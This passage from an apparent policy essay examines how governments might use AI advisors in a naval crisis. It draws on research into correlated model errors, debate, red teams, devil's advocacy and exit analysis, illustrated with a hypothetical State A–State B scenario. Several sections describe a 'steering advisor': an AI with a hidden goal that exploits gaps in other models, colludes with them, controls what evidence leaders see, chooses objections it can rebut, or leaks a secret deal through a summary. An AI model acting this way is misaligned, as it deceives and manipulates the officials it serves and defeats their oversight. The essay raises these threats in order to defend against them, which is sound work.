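Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on other tasks when they examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

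Adding more advisors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous judgements were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with a theoretical 99.99 per cent for independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reported that 32 models yielded only about two independent votes on similar tasks.

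Hossain and colleagues used a formula for this loss in which *n* advisors with average correlation *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The Pentagon's eight cleared vendors would be equivalent to 1.6 independent advisors if their models' errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding more vendors with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 1.8.

Pairing a strong model with a weaker one can work better than pairing it with another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a strong model is wrong on 8 per cent of two-way choices and a weak one on 34 per cent, roughly the averages in their test, both will be wrong on about 3.6 per cent. Two strong models with a correlation of 0.56 will both be wrong on 4.8 per cent. But the strong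 and weak models will disagree on about 35 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the two strong models. A cabinet using the mixed pair would therefore get less false reassurance but many more false alarms. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* similarly found that replacing one or two of the best models in a panel with less accurate ones could make the panel more accurate.

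None of these tests involved a crisis, and the correlation could be higher or lower when models judge a rival's intentions. In nearly every pair of models, one recommends nuclear threats more often than the other, but models that differ in general aggressiveness can still overlook the same diplomatic opening. The models' confidence is also not a reliable sign that an answer they share is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample of difficult science questions, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in wrong answers they shared.

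The tests also measured honest mistakes, whereas in engineered escalation the correlation between advisors' failures depends on where the fault comes from. An insider at one company can tamper with only one of the models, so a second developer offers more protection against tampering than the figures for honest error suggest. But if an advisor with a hidden goal knows what other models usually overlook, it can exploit those gaps, and the second advisor will then miss far more than its average error rate suggests. Advisors that can communicate with each other or recognise each other's work might also collude, which no measurement of accidental errors would reveal.

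### Debate between AI advisors

A leader might learn more from two advisors by having them argue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Results from experiments with human judges have been mixed but increasingly favourable. In most of these experiments, the judge answers questions about a long story that only the debaters have read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that written arguments for two competing answers did not help people choose the right one. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue over several rounds. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and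 colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help.

Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges consistently did better after a debate than after hearing a single advisor argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the results of this comparison were mixed on other tasks.

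In the successful experiments, the story contained the answer, and in Khan's experiment the judge could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. A crisis cabinet in State A has no text that settles whether State B's leaders would accept neutral inspection. One debater in these experiments was also always defending the right answer, whereas two AI advisors arguing over a 24-hour or a 48-hour deadline might both be wrong, and even a skilled debate between them would not produce an option that neither had proposed. Debate is therefore most useful on narrow factual disputes, such as what a State B official said and when, and State A's staff should be able to check each quotation against the original report.

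### Setting up two advisors in State A

State A would have to choose its advisors in peacetime. Its custodian could write invented crisis files with hidden faults, such as an ignored message or a false deadline, and record which faults each model misses. The useful measurement is how often two models miss the same faults. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a similar measure. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Kohli's human annotators were more independent than the models, so the custodian should also consider using a small team of people as one of the competing advisors.

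The two AI advisors should come from different developers, mainly to protect against tampering. They also need separate evidence feeds. If someone removes the diplomat's question from a summary that both advisors read, *r* is effectively 1 for that omission and the second advisor adds nothing. Two groups of staff should therefore collect the original reports independently, one for each advisor. The feeds will overlap, but no single person should be able to remove a report from both.

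Each advisor then answers the same questions in writing, without seeing the other's answers. Experts who speak in turn may suppress what they know to look right, an effect Krishna and Morgan noted in other economists' work. The custodian has to write the questions, because an advisor that frames the question can limit the answer. Once both answers are on file, the advisors can read and rebut each other.

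The cabinet should see the advisors' disagreements unedited. An official or a program that merges the advice into one text has made part of the decision, and a majority vote can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the others. A cabinet can't know in advance which model is right, but it can send someone to find out if it knows that they disagree.

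A cabinet that receives dozens of unmerged disagreements a day may end up in the paralysis that Mintz and Wayne described. The custodian should put forward only those that could change the next step, and keep the rest on file.

A government also needs enough suppliers to choose from. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A dispute like this can remove a competing advisor for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Losing one of eight suppliers of similar models would barely reduce the independence of the advice overall, but a crisis staff that relied on two would have no second model to compare with the first. State A should therefore keep a tested replacement ready.

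Suppose State A has done all this by day three, when the custodian asks both advisors whether State B would accept any form of inspection. Advisor One says no, citing the admiral's vow. Advisor Two says it might, citing the diplomat's question about a neutral country. The cabinet receives both answers with the two original reports attached, and the foreign minister can call the diplomat before State A's navy stops a ship.

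On day four, after disagreeing the day before, both advisors recommend the public deadline. Their agreement is a weak reason for the cabinet to give up the freedom to let talks continue, because two advisors that share many of their errors can agree on a deadline that leaves State B no way to comply. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven, on questions far easier to check than State B's intentions.

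## Red teams and devil's advocates

Both of State A's AI advisors recommended the public deadline on day four. A government whose advisors agree can still appoint a devil's advocate, which Janis listed among his remedies for groupthink. But officials use "red team" and "devil's advocate" loosely for three practices that need different people and produce different results.

| Practice | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
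|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A finished plan and the reasons for it | One person or a small team argues that the plan is wrong | Objections to the plan's assumptions |
| Playing the rival | The plan as the rival would see it, and evidence about the rival's leaders | Specialists take the parts of those leaders and decide how to respond | A predicted response, with reasons |
| Premortem | A plan that the group is about to adopt | Members imagine that it has failed and work backwards to the causes | A list of weaknesses to repair |

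### Playing the rival and imagining failure

Acting out a conflict can predict the other side's decisions better than thinking about it does. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green described six real conflicts to different sets of people and compared their predictions with what had happened. Game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, people using their own judgement 28 per cent, and groups that played the parties 64 per cent. Green and Scott Armstrong then tested a simpler method in *Role Thinking* (2011), asking people only to imagine how each side saw the dispute. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time across nine conflicts, barely better than guessing. The benefit of acting seems to come from making players react to one another. But the players worked from fair descriptions of each conflict, which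 a crisis staff may not have.

After consulting former officials and experts from 13 countries, Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023) recommended in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* that governments with nuclear weapons use red teams and premortems. They wanted an expert on the rival to play it, because an amateur tends to produce a caricature. They also described a trade-off in recruiting insiders, who know the subject and get on with the group but are gentler critics because of their loyalty.

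In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the group assumes that its plan has failed, so a member who names a flaw is doing the exercise well rather than being disloyal. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes a discussion that needed one. Thomson was an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House until 1966. In late 1964, some planners of air strikes on North Vietnam expected its government to ask for peace talks after six weeks of bombing. Someone asked what would happen if it didn't, and the answer was another four weeks of bombing. A premortem would have started by assuming that all ten weeks of bombing had failed to bring about talks.

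In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who assessed a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it after a premortem than after listing its pros and cons. This can reduce overconfidence, but a group can also lose confidence in a good plan, and the experiment did not show that the premortem led to better decisions.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Early experiments on devil's advocacy were encouraging. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students solve a company's problem in one of three ways. Some groups looked for consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members criticised the plan that the other half had written. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to offer a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. Both forms of criticism produced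 better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique did better than people who received only an expert's recommendation, while dialectical inquiry had no consistent advantage over the expert alone. The first comparison resembles a minister reading one AI advisor's memo with or without a critique attached. Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better at exposing bad assumptions. Schweiger and colleagues favoured dialectical inquiry, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups,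 although their devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish a plan.

These studies compared assigned criticism with little or no criticism. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared it with authentic dissent, from someone who holds the opposing view. She described two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. They could choose among eight bands, each $75,000 wide, and everyone privately favoured less than $150,000. The messages each person received were scripted. In some groups the script had one member argue for a high award, either as that member's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions.

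Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

In the second experiment, which Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. An accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every condition.

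| What the group knew about the dissenter | Effect on the group's solutions |
|---|---|
| Disagreed, and nobody had assigned the role | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Had the role; own view unknown | No significant difference |
| Had the role; privately agreed with the majority | No significant difference |
| Had the role; really believed the argument | No significant difference |

The last row is the most surprising because assigning the dissenter the role of devil's advocate removed the benefit, even though the dissenter was sincere, everyone knew it, and the words were the same. Neither experiment measured whether a group made the right decision, and typing messages between partitions is very different from deliberating in a cabinet room.

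Later studies support a more limited role for devil's advocates. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reported an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement among members did more than a devil's advocate to stop them from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups became less inclined to keep investing in a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. In a crisis that escalates day by day, a devil's advocate may therefore be most useful for bringing out existing disagreement.

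### Why a known role can raise confidence

When a group knows that a critic is playing a role, it has less reason to take the argument seriously because, as Nemeth pointed out, nobody can persuade an actor to change position. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that an assigned advocate also gains little by pressing hard, so the exercise can become a formality.

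A sincere colleague's objection is evidence that a plan is bad, even before the group considers the argument behind it. Suppose that one plan in four is bad, and that the colleague objects to 60 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones. When the colleague objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 25 to 50 per cent. An assigned advocate objects to every plan, so the group can learn only from the content of the objection.

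A weak challenge can also do harm by making a group much more confident in a plan while barely reducing the risk. Suppose a group starts with a 25 per cent chance that its plan is bad, and believes that its advocate would expose 80 per cent of bad plans and never cause a good one to be rejected. If the plan survives, the group concludes that the chance it is bad has fallen to about 6 per cent. But if the advocate really exposes only 20 per cent of bad plans, the chance is still 21 per cent.

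A serious written case against the plan may come closer to real dissent. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praised an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing why a purchase they have already chosen is wrong, and then have to defend the document under questioning. A crisis rarely allows several days, but State A's staff could write such papers in peacetime against the moves an advisor is likely to propose, such as public deadlines and automatic responses, and keep them ready.

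### The tame dissenters of the Vietnam years

Thomson saw President Johnson's government turn real dissenters into licensed ones, a process he called the "domestication" of dissenters. After George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate and called on him from time to time as the war grew. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had given the case for restraint a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he enjoyed being a White House superior's "favorite dove".

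Ball believed what he argued, which puts him in the last row of Nemeth's table. Once his colleagues saw dissent as his job, they could predict his objections and discount them. Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster without Ball, and his memoir can't settle whether they would have, because he shared Ball's doubts. But it describes a mechanism that the later experiments reproduced.

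Thomson described another pressure, which he called the "effectiveness" trap. Officials, even famous men with secure reputations, kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence on the next. As Vietnam became a more sensitive issue, senior generalists also displaced the specialists, who were mostly pessimistic. Without the specialists, a devil's advocate has only the generalists' papers to argue from.

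### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence created a permanent unit to challenge its own assessments after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, meaning "the opposite is true". Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that, after the 1973 war, a former head of Israel's signals intelligence unit searched for raw reports that had contradicted the official view. Analysts had judged most of them unreliable and never filed them, so a unit like Ipcha Mistabra would not have found them in the files.

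American intelligence considered a similar reform and never adopted it. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff for a way to challenge consensus automatically, and they interviewed senior officials about how it might work. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) recounts the officials' objections. Some said the role pushes a person toward extreme positions because everybody knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers could do, other than worry, with an objection that nobody had grounds to believe. The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to change anything.

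Israel's unit survived for five decades with varying influence. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a history of the unit, reported that the unit's effectiveness rose and fell with the intelligence chief's trust in its head. Its criticism strained relations with the analysts, who could then exclude it from discussions it needed to follow. The analysts' assessments were often too vague to challenge. As the volume of information grew, the small unit also found it harder to read what the much larger organisation was reading. By October 2023, according to Bar, the unit had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and it had lost its relevance.

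The Israeli military's devil's advocate unit did warn of a confrontation with Hamas before the attack of 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarised a Channel 12 report on a letter that the unit's head wrote that December. On 21 and 26 September he had sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers, challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He repeated the argument at an annual strategy session on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer to each other and the Palestinian Authority was recovering.

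The letter was written after the attack, and we should be careful about how much credit to give the unit. Its job is to contradict the prevailing view, so it was likely to have been right before any surprise attack. To judge its accuracy, we would need to know how often its other warnings proved wrong. The letter's argument was also about Hamas's motives and gave no date, place or form of attack. A "confrontation" could have meant another exchange of rockets.

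A sergeant in signals intelligence had more specific evidence. She had translated a captured Hamas plan for a mass assault and worked out which signs would show that Hamas was about to carry it out. She told senior intelligence officers by email that the plan no longer existed only on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, dated the email to late September or early October. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings that it sounded "imaginary". According to Bar, her superiors agreed on 28 September to discuss her findings after the holidays, but the attack came before the meeting. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reported that the army had dismissed an officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary".

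### Who gets a hearing

The unit's head had more access than most dissenters and reached the right people four times in a week, in writing and in person. But the published accounts mention no duty on anyone to answer him, test his claim or explain why the old assessment still held. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* described both papers as ignored. The sergeant had better evidence but less rank, and her superiors could postpone the discussion without consequences for themselves. His theory about Hamas's motives and her evidence of its preparations would have made a stronger case together than either did alone.

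Political leaders can also avoid or distrust unwelcome advice, whoever gives it. Bar wrote that military intelligence changed its annual assessment in March 2023 to warn that war was more likely, but that the political leadership blocked its request to brief the security cabinet. *The Warnings That Were Not Published*, an Israeli investigation (Avraham, 2026), described warnings from defence chiefs that year, postponed meetings, and a prime minister who was suspicious of their advice. Changing the format of a red team's paper would not have overcome these obstacles.

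ExComm was more receptive to Llewellyn Thompson's advice to wait 24 hours before the first interception. He knew the Soviet government firsthand, he spoke while colleagues were still drafting the plan, and he paired his objection with a change they could make that afternoon. Ball, by contrast, was asking a government to reverse a policy after it had committed troops and reputations to it. One success and a few failures can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a red team should work on steps the leader has not yet announced and attach a test or an amendment to each objection.

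### Language models as devil's advocates

An AI devil's advocate can produce an objection in seconds and faces no career risk for disagreeing. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI recommendation and added a language model that argued against either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. When the advocate argued against the recommendation, there was some evidence that groups became better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The advocate usually added little to the perceived workload, and people gave higher ratings to versions that answered the group's replies than to those that did not.

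A second study, on rank, was *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), in which Soohwan Lee and colleagues tested 48 people in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI advocate offered counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and members were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome, especially those in the minority. Higher satisfaction doesn't mean the decisions were more accurate, however, and in the 1986 experiment, assigned dissent between people lowered satisfaction. A cabinet may like an AI critic partly because its objections are easy to ignore.

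Chiang's results suggest that State A should use an AI devil's advocate to challenge the advisor's recommendation instead of the ministers' opinions. But the AI in that experiment made honest mistakes on cases that the group could examine for itself, whereas a steering advisor controls much of what the cabinet sees. If the advocate is a similar model, it will also tend to miss the same faults. Using the advisor as its own devil's advocate would be worse, because it could choose objections that it can rebut. Everyone would also know that the program was objecting on instructions, and Nemeth's human advocates failed under the same condition.

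### What a red team needs against a steering advisor

Suppose State A's red team works from the brief that includes the admiral's vow and omits the diplomat's question. The team may argue that the deadline is too short or that the patrol ships are exposed. The staff can then lengthen the deadline and reinforce the patrols, which makes the plan look stronger even though nobody has argued for neutral inspection. In the earlier arithmetic, the plan still has a 25 per cent chance of being bad, while the cabinet believes the chance is 6 per cent.

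A slanted profile of State B's president would do even more damage when a red team plays the rival. A premortem depends less on the brief, since members can draw on their own experience. State A could widen the premortem by also asking members to imagine that the plan failed because the advice was misleading, and to say what the advice left out.

The most important condition, as for competing advisors, is therefore separate evidence. The red team should read it before seeing anything the advisor has written, and should also speak to the officials who took the calls. Bar blamed part of Israel's failure on a change in how reports reached analysts. Collectors stopped sending relevant items directly to analysts and put everything into a shared pool, from which analysts were unlikely to pick material that contradicted their existing beliefs. If an AI advisor searches such a pool for the red team,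 the advisor is again choosing the evidence.

The team also needs to reach the leader without going through the officials whose plan it is attacking. Before an order goes out, the minister who supports the step should answer each main objection in a signed, written reply that cites evidence. The AI advisor should not draft the reply, because it can produce a fluent rebuttal at no risk to itself, while the minister may have to defend it later. To keep this manageable, the team could limit itself to two or three objections that would change the decision.

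Finally, the team has to oppose restraint as readily as escalation. If it only argues for caution, the leader will discount it as Johnson's advisers discounted Ball. Caution can also be the mistake, as it was in 2023, when Israel underestimated its enemy. The drawback of this rule is that the red team will sometimes side with a steering advisor. The team should therefore attack both the leading option and the strongest alternative, and have permission to report that it found no serious fault. Its objections will be more informative if it doesn't object every time. State A should also recruit at least one official who really opposes the step, without giving that person the title of devil's advocate.

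### Playing State B on the day of the deadline

It is 8 a.m. on day four, and State A's cabinet plans to announce at 2 p.m. that State B has 48 hours to let State A's navy inspect its ships. In the foreign ministry, a former ambassador to State B plays its president, and a retired naval officer and a specialist in State B's domestic politics play two of its ministers. Two other officials play State A's cabinet, so that each side has to respond to the other. None of the five has read the AI advisors' briefs. They have the original reports, a list of what State B has seen of State A's forces since day one, and the draft announcement.

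On the team playing State B, the naval officer estimates that new orders will take a day to reach every captain, which leaves their president one day to decide. The ambassador then asks about the proposal for neutral inspection. State A has not answered it, and a public deadline would look like a refusal. The domestic specialist warns that the armed forces would see obedience as surrender. The team decides to reject the deadline publicly, send warships to escort the next convoy, and repeat the proposal for neutral inspection through a third country.

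In the exercise, escorts are now approaching State A's patrols. Within minutes, one of the players representing State A asks for advance authority to fire. The real advisor has not proposed that step yet, but the exercise has shown how naturally it follows from the deadline.

A second team, working only from Advisor One's original brief, plays a president who has sworn never to submit and is testing State A's resolve. It predicts that State B will stall and then give way, and it recommends cutting the deadline to 24 hours. Like the first team, it has challenged the plan, but its recommendation makes the plan more dangerous.

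At noon the first team sends the leader a single page. In it, the team predicts escorts, lists the reports behind that prediction, and proposes testing it by answering the diplomat before announcing anything. The team also has to state the risk of waiting, which is that State B could land another cargo on the island in the meantime. The defence minister, who supports the deadline, has until one o'clock to show in writing that State B has already rejected neutral inspection, or to explain why State A should go ahead without asking. The minister has no evidence of a rejection, and the leader postpones the announcement by a day.

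## Requiring an analysis of how the rival can back down

State A's leader has put off the deadline by a day, and the staff can use the time to find out whether State B could comply with it. The red team happened to ask that question, but an exit analysis makes it compulsory. Before the cabinet approves any step that adds pressure, the staff must give it a short document on how State B's leaders could still stop or retreat, answering five questions about each exit option.

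- What would State B actually do?
- What would it cost State B's leaders at home?
- Do those leaders know that the exit exists and that State A would accept it?
- How long does it stay open, after subtracting the time State B needs to send out orders?
- Would the proposed step close it or raise its cost?

Each exit must also settle the dispute on terms State A can accept. Letting the ships pass unexamined would suit State B, but then State B would not be stopping anything.

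### The deadline and the automatic response

The draft announcement gives State B 48 hours to let State A's navy inspect its ships. The staff work from the original reports and from what the former ambassador knows about State B's politics.

| Exit for State B | Cost to its leaders at home | Do they know of it? | Time left | What the deadline does to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a neutral country inspect the ships | Moderate; they can call it their own idea | They raised it, but State A has not replied | As long as State A is willing | Turns it into a retreat under threat, unless the announcement accepts it |
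| Keep the next convoy in port and announce nothing | Low; few people would notice | Yes | Until the convoy sails | Closes it, because any delay now looks like obedience |
| Pause the convoys while State A pulls back its patrols | Moderate; each side gives something | No; nobody has proposed it | Until escorts and patrols meet | Makes it harder for State A, which would be retreating from its own deadline |
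| Accept inspection by State A's navy | Very high; the armed forces would see surrender | Yes | 48 hours, of which orders take 24 | Leaves it as the only exit in plain view |

The deadline undermines the three less harmful ways to back down and leaves State B's leaders with the one that would hurt them most. State A's cabinet could still answer the diplomat privately, name neutral inspection in the announcement as an acceptable way to comply, and allow four days instead of two. If the ministers refuse all three changes, they will at least know that they are demanding a surrender.

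An announced automatic response gives the rival less chance to back down. Suppose State A declares that any shot at its ships will trigger a strike on State B's nearest naval base, with no further decision by the cabinet. After an incident, State B's leaders could say that a captain had fired without orders, dismiss the captain, offer compensation and ask for talks. This would do them little political harm at home, but they would need several hours to learn what had happened, and the strike would come within minutes. They also can't prevent the strike by backing down in advance, because one nervous captain can trigger it against their wishes.

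State A could fix the plan by adding a six-hour delay and letting its leader cancel the strike. But the response would no longer be automatic, so it would lose some of the force that made the advisor recommend it.

### The last chance to turn aside

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other the "last clear chance" to turn aside. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) uses the example of a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

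The tactic closes the first driver's own exit, so everything depends on whether the other driver can still swerve. An exit analysis checks that.

Schelling added that a threat needs an assurance. Someone who hears "one more step and I shoot" will stop only if stopping seems safe. He also thought it harder to make a rival do something than to make it refrain. A government that refrains can claim it never meant to act, while one that reverses course in public visibly gives in. A demand for action also needs a deadline, and if the deadline is too soon, the rival can't comply even if it wants to. State A is publicly demanding action, and State B would need half of the time allowed just to send orders.

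In the earlier arithmetic, State B's expected loss from holding out was 5 without the deadline and 30 with it. The same arithmetic applies when State B has several ways to back down. Suppose it loses 10 by keeping the convoy in port, 20 by accepting neutral inspection under a deadline, and 40 by submitting to State A's navy.

| Situation | Expected loss from holding out | Cheapest exit | What State B does |
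|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, quiet exits open | 5 | 10 | Stands firm |
| Deadline, inspection by State A's navy only | 30 | 40 | Stands firm |
| Deadline, neutral inspection also accepted | 30 | 20 | Accepts neutral inspection |

Only the third combination gives State B both a reason to retreat and an exit it can afford.

The assurance matters too, because State B's leaders may fear that State A will accept the neutral inspection and then make a new demand that adds 40 to their losses. If they put the chance of that at *q*, their expected loss from the exit is 20 + 40*q*, and they take it only if *q* is below 25 per cent. A real government can't measure these losses, but its staff can often rank them, and that is enough to show when a step leaves open only the most damaging exit.

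The model also assumes that State B's leaders calculate calmly. Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, asked people how they would feel if an adversary used a major military escalation to coerce the United States. Among military respondents, 89 per cent expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29 per cent high levels of fear. Earlier research found that fear makes people more cautious and anger makes them more willing to take risks. State A's planners may be counting on fear, but officers in State B's position would mostly be angry.

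### Coercive diplomacy

Alexander George studied how governments use threats to make a rival stop or reverse something it has already begun. He called this defensive use of threats coercive diplomacy, as distinct from blackmail, which uses threats to extract something new from a victim. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George and Simons, 1994), a book on American cases, he identified four decisions a government has to make: what to demand, how much urgency to create, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer something in return. A full ultimatum contains a demand, a time limit and a threat, but no offer.

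The size of the demand affects how strongly the rival resists. If State A asks for something that matters more to State B than to State A, State B will be more determined. State A can therefore make it easier for State B to back down by narrowing its demand. State A needs to know that the ships carry no missiles, but its own sailors don't have to inspect them.

An inducement can range from a small face-saving gesture to a substantial concession. George thought an inducement could achieve what a threat alone could not, provided the rival believed the offer. An AI advisor may not propose one, since the models in Payne's simulated crises never chose a concession.

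George also distinguished an ultimatum from weaker forms of pressure. In the "try-and-see" approach, a government makes a demand and takes one limited step, then waits for the reaction before deciding on another. In the "gradual turning of the screw", it warns at the start that pressure will grow step by step. He noticed that governments sometimes moved from one form to another without meaning to, as State A did between its warning on day one and the draft ultimatum on day four.

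One of the book's seven cases, the American pressure on Japan in 1941, "boomeranged". The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer and later called on it to withdraw its forces from China. Japan's leaders regarded withdrawal as a humiliation, but their fuel reserves were shrinking, so waiting offered no way out either. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December. An analysis of how Japan could back down would have shown that the embargo limited its time to decide, while the demand made retreat very hard for its leaders to accept. The United States might still have judged the demand right, but it would have had a stronger reason to prepare for war.

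### What Kennedy offered Khrushchev

President Kennedy removed one of his own ways to back down before the Cuban missile crisis began. On 4 and 13 September 1962 he warned publicly that the United States would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba. The first edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) explains that he did so largely to calm critics at home, and that he thought the Soviets were very unlikely to put missiles there. The promise seemed to carry little risk when he made it, but a month later he could not accept the missiles without breaking it.

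George and colleagues found hardly any mention in accounts of ExComm's meetings of whether Soviet leaders could still retreat. Robert Kennedy raised the question on 19 October, but nobody had the job of answering it. The president supplied much of the answer himself. He believed that Khrushchev was rational and would change course if he had time and saw that the United States was determined. He did not want to back Khrushchev into a corner, and he kept his demand small, seeking the removal of the missiles but not of Castro.

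On 26 October Khrushchev wrote that he could withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second message, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson advised Kennedy that the important thing for Khrushchev was being able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. Thompson had identified a way for Khrushchev to back down, its value to him at home, and the words he could use to defend it.

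Kennedy offered both concessions that evening, in very different ways.

| | Promise not to invade Cuba | Removal of missiles from Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| How Kennedy offered it | In a letter that the White House released | In a private talk between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin |
| What Khrushchev could do with it | Tell the world that he had protected Cuba | Tell a few colleagues that he had got something in return |
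| Cost to Kennedy | Giving up an invasion he had not chosen | If it became known, the charge that he had sold out an ally |
| Who knew on the American side | Everyone | The president and eight advisers |

The eight advisers were Robert Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Thompson, George Ball, Theodore Sorensen and Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy. Vice President Johnson, the director of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs were not among them, and nobody told the Turkish government. Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that the Turkish part of the arrangement had to stay secret and said that the president needed an answer the next day. The offer combined a short deadline with two ways to back down, and Khrushchev accepted it on 28 October. The United States had taken its missiles out of Turkey by the following April.

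We can't be sure which offer mattered more. Khrushchev appears to have been ready to accept the public terms before Dobrynin's report on Turkey reached him, in which case the promise not to invade may have been enough. The settlement also infuriated Castro, who learned of the withdrawal from the news. He refused to allow inspections in Cuba, so Kennedy never turned his promise into a formal agreement. Khrushchev's colleagues held the affair against him when they removed him from power two years later.

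Secrecy made the Turkish missile trade possible, but it also led most of the American government to believe that pressure alone had worked. The need for secrecy complicates any rule that exit options must be written down, because a paper circulated to all of ExComm in 1962 could easily have leaked and ruined the trade. State A should therefore keep sensitive exits in an annex that only the leader and a few advisers see. The annex should also stay off any system the AI advisor can read, because an advisor that wanted to wreck a private arrangement would only have to mention it in a widely read summary.

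### What a list of options does to a choice

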